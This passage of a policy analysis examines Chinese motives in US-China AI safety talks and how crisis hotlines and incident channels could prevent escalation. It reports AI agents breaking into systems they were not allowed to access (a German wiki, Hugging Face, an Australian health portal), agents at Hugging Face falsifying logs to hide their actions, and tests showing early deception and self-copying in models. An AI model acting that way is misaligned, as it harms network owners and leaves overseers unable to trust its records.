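| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent; China speaks only of human control of AI | Only announced | A text, a settled scope and Chinese confirmation |
| Joint guardrails | Trump | Only announced | Any content |

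## What Beijing wants from AI safety talks

The Chinese diplomats who complained about chips in Geneva may have cared little about AI risk, or they may have cared about it and thought the Americans were exploiting it. The official talks fit either explanation, but what Chinese leaders say elsewhere, and what Chinese laboratories and regulators do at home, suggests that Beijing has mixed motives. It fears some of the same dangers as Washington, wants relief from export controls and a say over global rules, and suspects that safety is a means of holding China back.

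Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on July 17, 2026. In his speech, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He then opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, which are terms Chinese officials usually use for American technology restrictions. He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", as quoted in Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

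Xi's speech to visiting heads of government was partly promotional, and he conceded nothing by giving it. But Chinese officials take their positions from him, so a Chinese delegate can now both raise the loss of human control with the Americans and complain about chip controls without departing from what Xi has said.

### Chips and global rules

Beijing openly wants the export controls lifted. In August 2026 a speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged countries to protect supply chains and "effectively break resource bottlenecks", a phrase that could cover electricity or data but fits the complaint about chips very well. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute suggests the controls raise an obvious question for Beijing: if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's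 access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

It is harder to say how much Beijing would give in return for relief. It prefers domestic chips, so it may care less about buying American ones than about getting the chipmaking equipment Chinese factories need to make substitutes.

China's ambition to shape global rules is easier to see. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai during the July conference, though some commentators still describe the organization as a proposal. Xi announced an aid package at the same time. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars, open cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system.

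Nothing in that package limits what anyone may build. It should win China support among developing countries, which have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and this gives Beijing a reason unrelated to safety to favor the UN. Still, some UN-centered ideas from China do concern safety. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing, proposed a UN framework for frontier AI with cross-border testing, early warning and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

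Chinese developers also gain influence by publishing their model weights. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer's research team at Trivium estimates that roughly 70% of adapted models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese model. She regards open release as a geopolitical position as well as a business strategy. A safety agreement that banned publishing the weights of dangerous models would therefore hurt Chinese developers more than the leading American companies, which mostly keep their best models closed.

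Chinese officials know that open release has risks. A government-backed safety framework published in 2025 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But it proposed only to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to another. A Carnegie Endowment commentary criticized this proposal as unsatisfying. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open release.

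### Safety as containment

Chinese suspicion of American motives was evident in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on distillation, and better protect model weights. He hoped these steps would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

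An editorial in the same newspaper, a nationalist tabloid run by the Communist Party, called this a "Cold War playbook". *Targeting China's AI* said that Amodei wanted to choke off China first and then bargain with it over a slowdown. The summary is hostile, but Amodei's essay gives it some support. He wanted both a wider lead and China's cooperation, and a Chinese reader could easily conclude that the lead was meant to force the cooperation.

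Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, was more sarcastic. It wrote that the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favorable policies at home and keep investors excited, and it compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes China Daily's view that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and that the planned dialogue was a chance to do so. The newspaper was rejecting a slowdown designed by American companies, not talks between the governments.

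Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that even those talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who reports the warning in The Korea Times, thinks Chinese officials fear this because they have seen Washington invoke national security to justify blacklists and export controls. By late October the Department of Homeland Security had also ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems, citing data security among other risks, Global Times reported. Even a Chinese official who takes AI risk seriously could wonder whether Washington would use a failed safety test to justify another ban.

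Chinese scholars also tend to cite a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei was protecting his company from cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that portraying AI as dangerous makes a company look like strategic infrastructure and raises its valuation. Both may be right about the incentive, but a company can profit from an accurate warning, so the incentive doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

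Beijing also imposes some of the same kinds of restrictions it complains about, though both governments see their own as prudent and the other's as aggressive. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, on national security grounds and barred Manus's executives from leaving the country during the investigation, as Yaqiu Wang recounts in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). By the end of October it also had new export controls on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

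### The same argument in reverse

Chinese skeptics have a case against negotiating that closely resembles the American one. The last premise below is one they could fairly add. The others come from Chinese statements:

1. A slowdown helps the United States, which is ahead.
2. The United States abandons agreements when it no longer likes them.
3. Washington uses talk of safety to restrict Chinese technology.
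4. China could not check what American companies do with models they have not released.

Therefore China should not accept limits on its AI.

American opponents of a limit say that it would help China, and Chinese skeptics say that it would help America. The two cases conflict on this point because, in a race between two countries, the same limit can't give each an advantage over the other.

Who gains depends on the terms. Suppose that China is eight months behind and that both countries keep their word. If both freeze development for a year, China is still eight months behind when the year is over, so the freeze protects the American lead. If both instead accept a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, China can go on working for eight months until it reaches the ceiling, and the lead disappears. Chinese skeptics have good reason to fear a freeze, and American opponents have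 good reason to fear a ceiling. Neither has shown that every limit favors the other side. (Both could still be right to fear cheating, which doesn't depend on who is ahead.)

Beijing objects to limits that would lock in its disadvantage, but it has kept agreeing to meet. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, welcomed cooperation on AI in a June commentary, although Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) stresses that the welcome was conditional.

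### Arms control as a "struggle"

American skeptics sometimes add that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, regards arms control as a form of "struggle". The Chinese word, *douzheng*, is less violent than the translation. Party and military documents use it for any long contest, including a diplomatic one. China's 2015 defense white paper, for example, calls preparation for "military struggle" a guarantee for "safeguarding peace, containing crises and winning wars". An officer who calls arms control a struggle expects China's negotiators to protect the country's position and gain what they can, but he may still want an agreement.

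China's nuclear history gives a better idea of how this works. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had no bomb yet, called the treaty "a big fraud" and said the three powers wanted to preserve their nuclear monopoly. Global Times said nearly the same thing about AI in 2026. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and never joined the treaty. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, two months after what it said was its last test.

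If Beijing thinks about AI as it did about nuclear weapons, it will refuse a cap on development while it is behind and become more willing as it catches up. That gives Americans some reason to expect little from an early proposal for a cap. But the nuclear precedent may not apply to AI. Chinese leaders thought they needed a bomb to survive American and later Soviet threats, and China's own bomb did not endanger China, whereas a Chinese AI system that escaped its developer's control could.

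Beijing also uses arms control talks to apply pressure on other issues. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue for similar reasons, whatever Chinese officials think about AI risk.

The nuclear record and one word of military vocabulary are indirect evidence about AI. Concordia found that China's most recent white paper on arms control addressed the use of AI with dangerous chemicals but left out biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the three dangers that the House Democrats listed in September as reasons to talk.

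### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese officials have less reason to flatter foreigners when they talk about AI risk to a domestic audience, so those statements are better evidence of what they believe. In early 2026, state media mentioned the "loss of control" of AI after a study session for the country's top leaders, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. In September, the AI regulator raised the same danger, along with the use of AI in biology. That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay calling for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. Schaefer notes that Chen discussed some existential risks and hinted that American laboratories were hypocrites.

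Chinese officials don't rank these dangers the way Amodei does. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a safety report that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Jake Sullivan also heard from Chinese officials who found the idea a bit abstract. The report predates the 2026 statements, so official opinion may have changed since.

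Chinese agencies have responded most visibly to more immediate risks. In the spring of 2026, many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a person's computer, which they nicknamed "the lobster". The Ministry of State Security and the national cyber emergency team warned about it. The ministry's "safe lobster farming manual" became a topic with more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and standards officials then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program. The agencies were mainly worried about security on ordinary computers, but an agent doing things its user never intended is also a small version of what happened at Hugging Face.

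### Research and testing

Concordia, a Beijing-based group that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier model safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Thorbecke. Part of that increase may reflect growth in AI research as a whole, and developers may not read many of the papers that universities publish.

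Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that the models posed some real risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and showed early signs of deception and of being able to copy themselves. Models trained to reason at length were more capable but less safe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites this similarity as a sign that recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided".

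China has also set up institutions for this work. In February 2025 several organizations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a safety working group at China's main AI standards body. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's test results.

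Zhou and three other prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, also sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of shared research priorities that Casper and Mindermann (2026) drafted with scientists from several countries. They all take part as individuals, and Wang points out that Chinese experts can advise the state but can't put independent pressure on it. Still, their work shows that China has people who know how to test a model, so if Beijing sends only diplomats to the AI dialogue, a lack of such people won't be the reason.

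### Developers and regulators

Chinese developers do less on safety than Chinese researchers. Concordia found that only five of ten leading developers reported safety evaluations, even though a company could qualify by publishing results alongside just one release in the past year. The state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia, which also monitors frontier models, found in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving but safety against loss of control was not.

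Individual companies show signs of change. In September and October 2026, Concordia reported that one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had come out in stages, that another, Kimi, had new curbs on offensive cyber use, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. It is too early to know whether these steps will last once they start to drive customers away.

China's binding rules on generative AI began with political requirements. Wang explains that providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability. She argues that Beijing considers keeping the Communist Party in power a core part of "AI safety." Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements in technical safety standards as well. An American negotiator who agreed to "exchange safety standards" could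 therefore receive a document largely about censorship, and would do better to name each risk individually.

China's binding AI rules now cover more than politics. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. That regulation protects consumers, but China's measures on the most extreme risks are mostly guidance. The AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and China's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A standards body has mapped 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards to address them.

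On June 29, 2026, a meeting of China's cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang called for "holding the bottom line on AI safety" and for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for a system that would require developers to pass tests before releasing a model. If China builds such a system and applies it to dangerous abilities, it will have gone further than the US government, whose pre-release review is voluntary.

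### Does China take AI risk seriously?

The best evidence for doubt is Chinese companies' reluctance to talk to Americans. In July 2026, members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but several of China's leading technology companies would not see them, which Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chairman, called "itself a data point". Analysts quoted in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

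The refusals show that Americans will struggle to learn how Chinese developers work, but they are weaker evidence of whether those developers worry about AI. The visitors were gathering material for a report to Congress on Chinese technology, and they arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot, one of the companies, of misusing Anthropic's models. A company lawyer would have advised against the meeting even if the engineers were very worried about losing control of AI. Chinese executives also have reason to avoid seeming independent of the state, as Wang shows with the Manus case. Unofficial meetings have fared better, with Chinese and Western groups holding about a dozen since 2023, according to Thorbecke.

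The evidence suggests that Beijing takes misuse and political instability seriously and has begun to worry about loss of control, but has not yet made its developers do much about it. The claim that Beijing doesn't take AI risk seriously is therefore too strong. A government that thought the danger was an American invention would have little reason to warn its own citizens about agents, test whether models can help with biological weapons, or plan a testing regime. Schaefer adds that Beijing will not accept the idea that China's own progress is the problem.

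Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He could be right even if Chinese officials are frightened of AI, because they could still exaggerate their compliance or hold out for chips. But they could also want American warnings about runaway agents, even if they think every American proposal to slow down is a trap.

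## How communication channels reduce accidents and misjudgement

If Beijing does want American warnings about runaway agents, it shares an aim with supporters of talks in Washington. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*, Rocco writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, hopes for "direct communications and incident reporting to help avoid miscalculation". But a warning is useful only if one government sends it in time and the other believes it, and governments have failed at both in past crises.

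### From an accident to a confrontation

Supporters of talks worry about a chain of events that could run like this:

1. Something goes wrong. An AI agent breaks into a foreign network, for example.
2. The victim's government can't tell who did it, or whether anyone meant to.
3. It assumes the worst and prepares to hit back. The rival sees the preparations and assumes the worst as well.
4. Leaders on both sides think they have very little time.
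5. One of them responds, and the other takes the response for an unprovoked attack.

The first two steps are familiar from ordinary hacking. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into unclassified Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators took weeks to identify the culprits as two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq over the break-ins in the meantime.

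The later steps are less likely in peacetime. A company can disconnect its machines while its government investigates, and governments have rarely answered a hack with force. The chain is much more dangerous during another crisis, such as a standoff over Taiwan. Officials who already expect a war may see an intruder in the power grid as the start of it, and they may fear a blackout if they wait for proof.

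A message can interrupt the chain at almost any point. Governments can announce risky tests beforehand. If a company discovers that its agent has escaped, its government can warn the victim. If the victim discovers the agent first, it can ask before responding. Even after a response, leaders can explain themselves and stop. But the later a message comes, the more suspicious its recipient will be.

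### What a denial is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An AI agent breaks into a power company, and the victim's government thinks it 40% likely that the rival government ordered an attack and 60% likely that the break-in was an accident. The rival issues a denial 90% of the time after an accident and 60% of the time after an attack.

Out of 100 such break-ins, 40 are attacks and 60 are accidents. Denials follow 24 of the attacks and 54 of the accidents. So 24 of the 78 denials are lies, and a government that hears a denial should lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 40% to about 31%.

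The rival could also hand over technical logs, which record what the agent did. Suppose it does this 80% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time after an attack. The estimate after any message is then

0.4 × *a* / (0.4 × *a* + 0.6 × *b*)

where *a* is how often the message follows an attack and *b* is how often it follows an accident. The last two rows of the table assume that whether the rival issues a denial has no effect on whether it supplies logs.

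| What the victim's government receives | After an accident | After an attack | New estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 90% | 60% | 31% |
| No denial | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| Logs | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No logs | 20% | 90% | 75% |
| A denial and logs | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| A denial but no logs | 18% | 54% | 67% |

A message is credible if an attacker would rarely send it. A denial is weak evidence because an attacker could easily issue one too. Logs are stronger evidence because an attacker would have to fake logs that matched what the victim had found on its own machines. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything would be stronger still, since few attackers alert their targets. If such warnings followed 30% of accidents and 2% of attacks, receiving one would lower an estimated 40% chance of an attack to about 4%.

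Opponents object that Beijing may lie. The example already assumes that an attacker lies 60% of the time, and a denial is still some evidence of innocence. If attackers issued denials as often as innocent governments did, a denial would provide no evidence, but logs would still lower the estimate to 8%.

Silence is harder to deal with. If no denial comes, the estimate rises from 40% to about 73%, so an unanswered line can make matters worse. How much worse depends on how quickly the victim's government hits back. Suppose it does so whenever it thinks an attack more than 35% likely. If it learns nothing from the rival, it hits back after all 100 break-ins, including the 60 accidents. With a line, it hits back only after the 22 silences, and only 6 of those were accidents. A more patient government, which hits back above 50%, would have held its fire every time if it had learned nothing. With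 the line, it too hits back after the 22 silences, and 6 of its responses are mistakes it would not otherwise have made. (It also responds to 16 real attacks.)

All this assumes that the rival normally answers. If Beijing ignored the line 70% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack, silence would raise the estimated probability of an attack only from 40% to 43%. An unanswered call is less alarming when the rival is known for not answering, though the line is also less useful.

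### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. It carried typed text, not voice, which gave each side time to translate a message and think about the answer.

The Washington-Moscow hotline was first put to serious use in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. Moscow sent the first message, and the two governments exchanged about 20 over the following days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft toward it. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and Egypt had been claiming that American planes were taking part in Israel's attacks,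 so Moscow could have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president.

Johnson's message was credible partly because he sent it early and partly because the Soviet ships could watch what the planes did next. But the line made threats quicker to deliver too. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

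The United States used the hotline again during the 1973 Middle East war, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that notify each other about weapons, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. These offices are a closer model for an AI incident channel than a line between presidents. Their staff send routine messages, so they know the equipment works and who is at the other end.

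President Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interfering in the American election. He was trying to deter a deliberate act, and a communication line is much less useful for that than for clearing up a misunderstanding.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 aimed to stop incidents before they became crises. American and Soviet crews had spent years harassing each other, and their ships had sometimes collided. The agreement banned simulated attacks on each other's ships and required crews to signal their maneuvers. The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. A captain who knew the rules could tell an ordinary maneuver from a threatening one without calling anybody. Serious incidents became less common afterward, but relations were also improving in the early 1970s, so the decline can't all be credited to the agreement. It also could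 not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

### Washington and Beijing

China's record is worse, and critics are right to raise it. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton apologized, and American officials said targeters had relied on faulty maps. President Jiang Zemin did not take Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. An American envoy then went to Beijing with a detailed explanation, but the Chinese government rejected it as unconvincing.

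Even if the American explanation was true, Beijing could not check it, because the evidence of how American officials had chosen the target was in American files. An explanation of an AI accident would have the same weakness if it were only a company's account of what its engineers had intended.

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. Rush Doshi, who was China director at Biden's National Security Council, says Chinese officials didn't answer the line in 2001, according to Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*. It isn't clear which line he means, since the two militaries had no dedicated telephone link until 2008. China released the 24 crew members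 after 11 days, once Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death.

The collision was an accident, and both governments knew within hours whose planes had been involved. They argued over who was to blame and whether the American plane should have been there. A working telephone might have saved time on the first day of the crisis, but it would not have settled those questions.

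Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, along with climate talks, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Beijing used the same tactic in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks.

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, but the People's Liberation Army did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. Doshi sees some value in one but doubts "whether the Chinese will use the hotline, which historically they haven't done".

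In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared the United States was about to attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no attack was coming, and Li took the call. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to prevent a misunderstanding. He was offering information that Beijing badly wanted, unlike Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, whose call China declined in 2023.

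China's refusal to answer in 2023 was partly a protest against the shooting down of the balloon. A government can show anger by not answering the phone, but only if the other side wants to talk. Beijing would have the same incentive to ignore an AI channel if Washington treated every use of it as a sign of good relations. It has less reason to ignore a technical office that asks whether a particular AI agent belongs to a Chinese company, especially if the office also sends warnings that help Chinese network operators.

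Even the suspension of a voluntary measure can give early warning. War on the Rocks points out that governments can easily drop such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. But if China had exchanged incident reports every month for two years and then suddenly stopped, American officials would know that something had changed.

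### Whether a line encourages recklessness

A crisis line could lead a government to take more risks. If Chinese commanders expect a phone call to clear up any accident, they may let their pilots fly closer to American planes or supervise their AI agents less. Chinese strategists have made this objection about the United States, comparing crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. They argue that American planes would patrol near China's coast with less fear of the consequences. This concern may be one reason Beijing has been slow to answer crisis calls.

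Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much behavior changes. Suppose, for illustration, that each dangerous encounter has a 10% chance of becoming a serious crisis, and that a reliable communication line lowers this to 4%. The number of encounters would have to grow to more than two and a half times its old level for the line to do more harm than good. If the line lowered the chance only to 9%, an increase of more than a ninth would be enough.

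AI accidents are less prone to this problem than patrols are, because a company gains nothing from losing control of its agents, while a commander does gain something from having his pilots fly close to an American plane. A Chinese company could save money on supervision if its government smoothed over every escape, but the public and regulators would still be angry about the damage at home.

### What these crises show about cause

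None of these incidents led to war between the powers involved, even when nobody answered. The record is too short to show either that lines make no difference, as an opponent might conclude, or that the 1963 hotline worked, as a supporter might. Suppose the chance of war is 2% in a crisis without a line and 1% in a crisis with one. The chance that ten crises in a row would all end peacefully is then 82% without a line and 90% with one. Even a halving of the risk would therefore be hard to detect from ten crises.

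Leaders also choose when to communicate. Johnson and Kosygin wanted to stay out of the 1967 war, so they might have avoided a clash by communicating through their ambassadors instead. China may have refused Austin's call because relations were already bad.

The individual cases do show how a message can help or fail. Johnson's 1967 message gave Moscow a fact it needed and did not have, whereas Beijing could not check the explanation Washington gave it in 1999. Supporters of an AI channel can reasonably use these cases to decide what the channel should carry, but the cases don't prove that it will prevent a war.

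### When AI agents enter other people's systems

In 2026, several AI agents got into systems where they did not belong. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an article by Imran Khalid, describes how OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki that spring and posted on it about 18,000 times. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. According to VOA, Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

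Khalid says that no Chinese model or laboratory was involved in the German and Hugging Face incidents. Chinese companies may report less, so this doesn't show that Chinese agents behave better. But the best-known accidents so far are American, so the United States is currently more likely than China to need its rival to believe that an incident was a mistake.

Beijing might not find that easy. A contributor to ChinaFile thinks the prospect of someone using a model like Mythos against China probably worries its leaders a great deal. Khalid cites a report that the National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive operations. If officials in Beijing in the worked example initially thought an attack was 70% likely instead of 40%, a denial would lower their estimate only to 61%, while logs would lower it to about 23%.

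Investigators can trace a break-in to a particular AI model and still not know who was responsible. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organizations. An American investigator who traced that campaign to an American model might have suspected an accident at an American company, while a Chinese investigator who found the same model in a Chinese network might suspect the US government. In both cases the developer is best placed to identify the user, which is one reason governments would need each other's help.

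The logs may be less reliable than the worked example assumes. The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs to try to conceal their actions, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. If a company can't trust its own records, even an honest American government might have nothing convincing to send. A Chinese government that had come to expect logs would then think an attack more likely, even though the incident was an accident. The two sides would do better to compare several kinds of evidence, including records from the victim and from the network providers in between, which an agent is less likely to have altered.

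Logs also contain information a company wants to keep secret, such as what its model can do. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A company could limit the risk by sharing only the part of the logs that concerns the victim's network, much of which the victim can already see.

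The victim of an escaped agent may be the first to notice it, as Hugging Face was. The channel agreed in September 2026 would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings, and each government would need someone who could get an answer from a company within hours.

The two governments would also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch incidents early, when a warning is most convincing, but it could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully. Chan's would produce few messages, and most would arrive after the damage.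 One solution is to let technical staff handle minor cases and save urgent warnings for the cases Chan describes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also make a government believe its rival did something it didn't. In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write up the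 finding as a standard intelligence report.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The account relies on unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

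Boarding the ship might not have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and didn't believe China's denial. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with American experts present and found none of the chemicals. The affair humiliated and angered the Chinese government but didn't lead to fighting.

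A call to Beijing in 2026 would probably not have corrected the error either, because China would have denied carrying nuclear components whether or not it was carrying them. Better checking within the American government corrected it. Officials familiar with the systems said there was no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Washington can set one without negotiating with anybody. A channel would have been useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because American officials could have told Beijing what they were looking for and offered a joint search, like the one that ended the *Yinhe* affair.

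### Weapons that act faster than leaders can talk

Military AI worsens the fourth step of the chain, the shortage of time. Armed forces want AI partly because it shortens the time between seeing a target and acting. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* warns that such systems could inadvertently trigger a conflict. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a scenario both governments want to avoid, in which one side's autonomous weapon responds to a provocation, the other side's system responds in turn, and the exchange escalates too fast for any human to intervene.

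A hotline can't interrupt an exchange that lasts ten seconds, because getting a president to a telephone and finding an interpreter takes much longer. Financial markets dealt with a similar problem by building in delays. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Because the futures exchange had installed an automatic safeguard beforehand, trading in one important contract stopped for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

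The military equivalent would be a rule that an autonomous system may defend itself but must get human approval before firing on anything else. According to The Straits Times, Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in November that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both militaries followed such a rule, a clash between two drones would be less likely to escalate, and leaders would have time to use the line before anyone ordered a larger response.

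The two governments would have to agree on any such rule before a crisis. Their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons contained a single principle that both could accept, and Mint notes that it still took more than a year to negotiate.

Governments can also use a channel to explain in advance what their systems will do. If China told the United States that its unmanned ships automatically turn toward any vessel within a certain distance, an American captain would be less likely to mistake the turn for an attack. A military won't want to reveal much of this, because an enemy could exploit it. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement shows that rivals can share signals and simple rules without sharing battle plans.

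Both militaries would have to take part. In September 2026, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, published a proposal drafted with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It calls for including the People's Liberation Army and China's security ministries, on the grounds that civilian AI regulators could not deal with some of the most serious risks. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, also suggest an official dialogue on military uses of AI. Including the army could make the channel less reliable, though, because Beijing suspended military talks in 2022. A separate civilian line for incidents involving escaped AI agents might stay open even if a dispute ended the military talks.

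### False alarms about nuclear attack

Leaders have even less time to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground may want to decide sooner whether to launch them, before anyone has ruled out a false alarm.

Warning systems produced false alarms before modern AI. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers called off the alert within minutes because they could check independent sources, the satellites and radars, and saw no missiles. A military that used AI to combine all its sensors into one assessment could lose that safeguard, especially if the assessment looked as official as the report about the Chinese ship.

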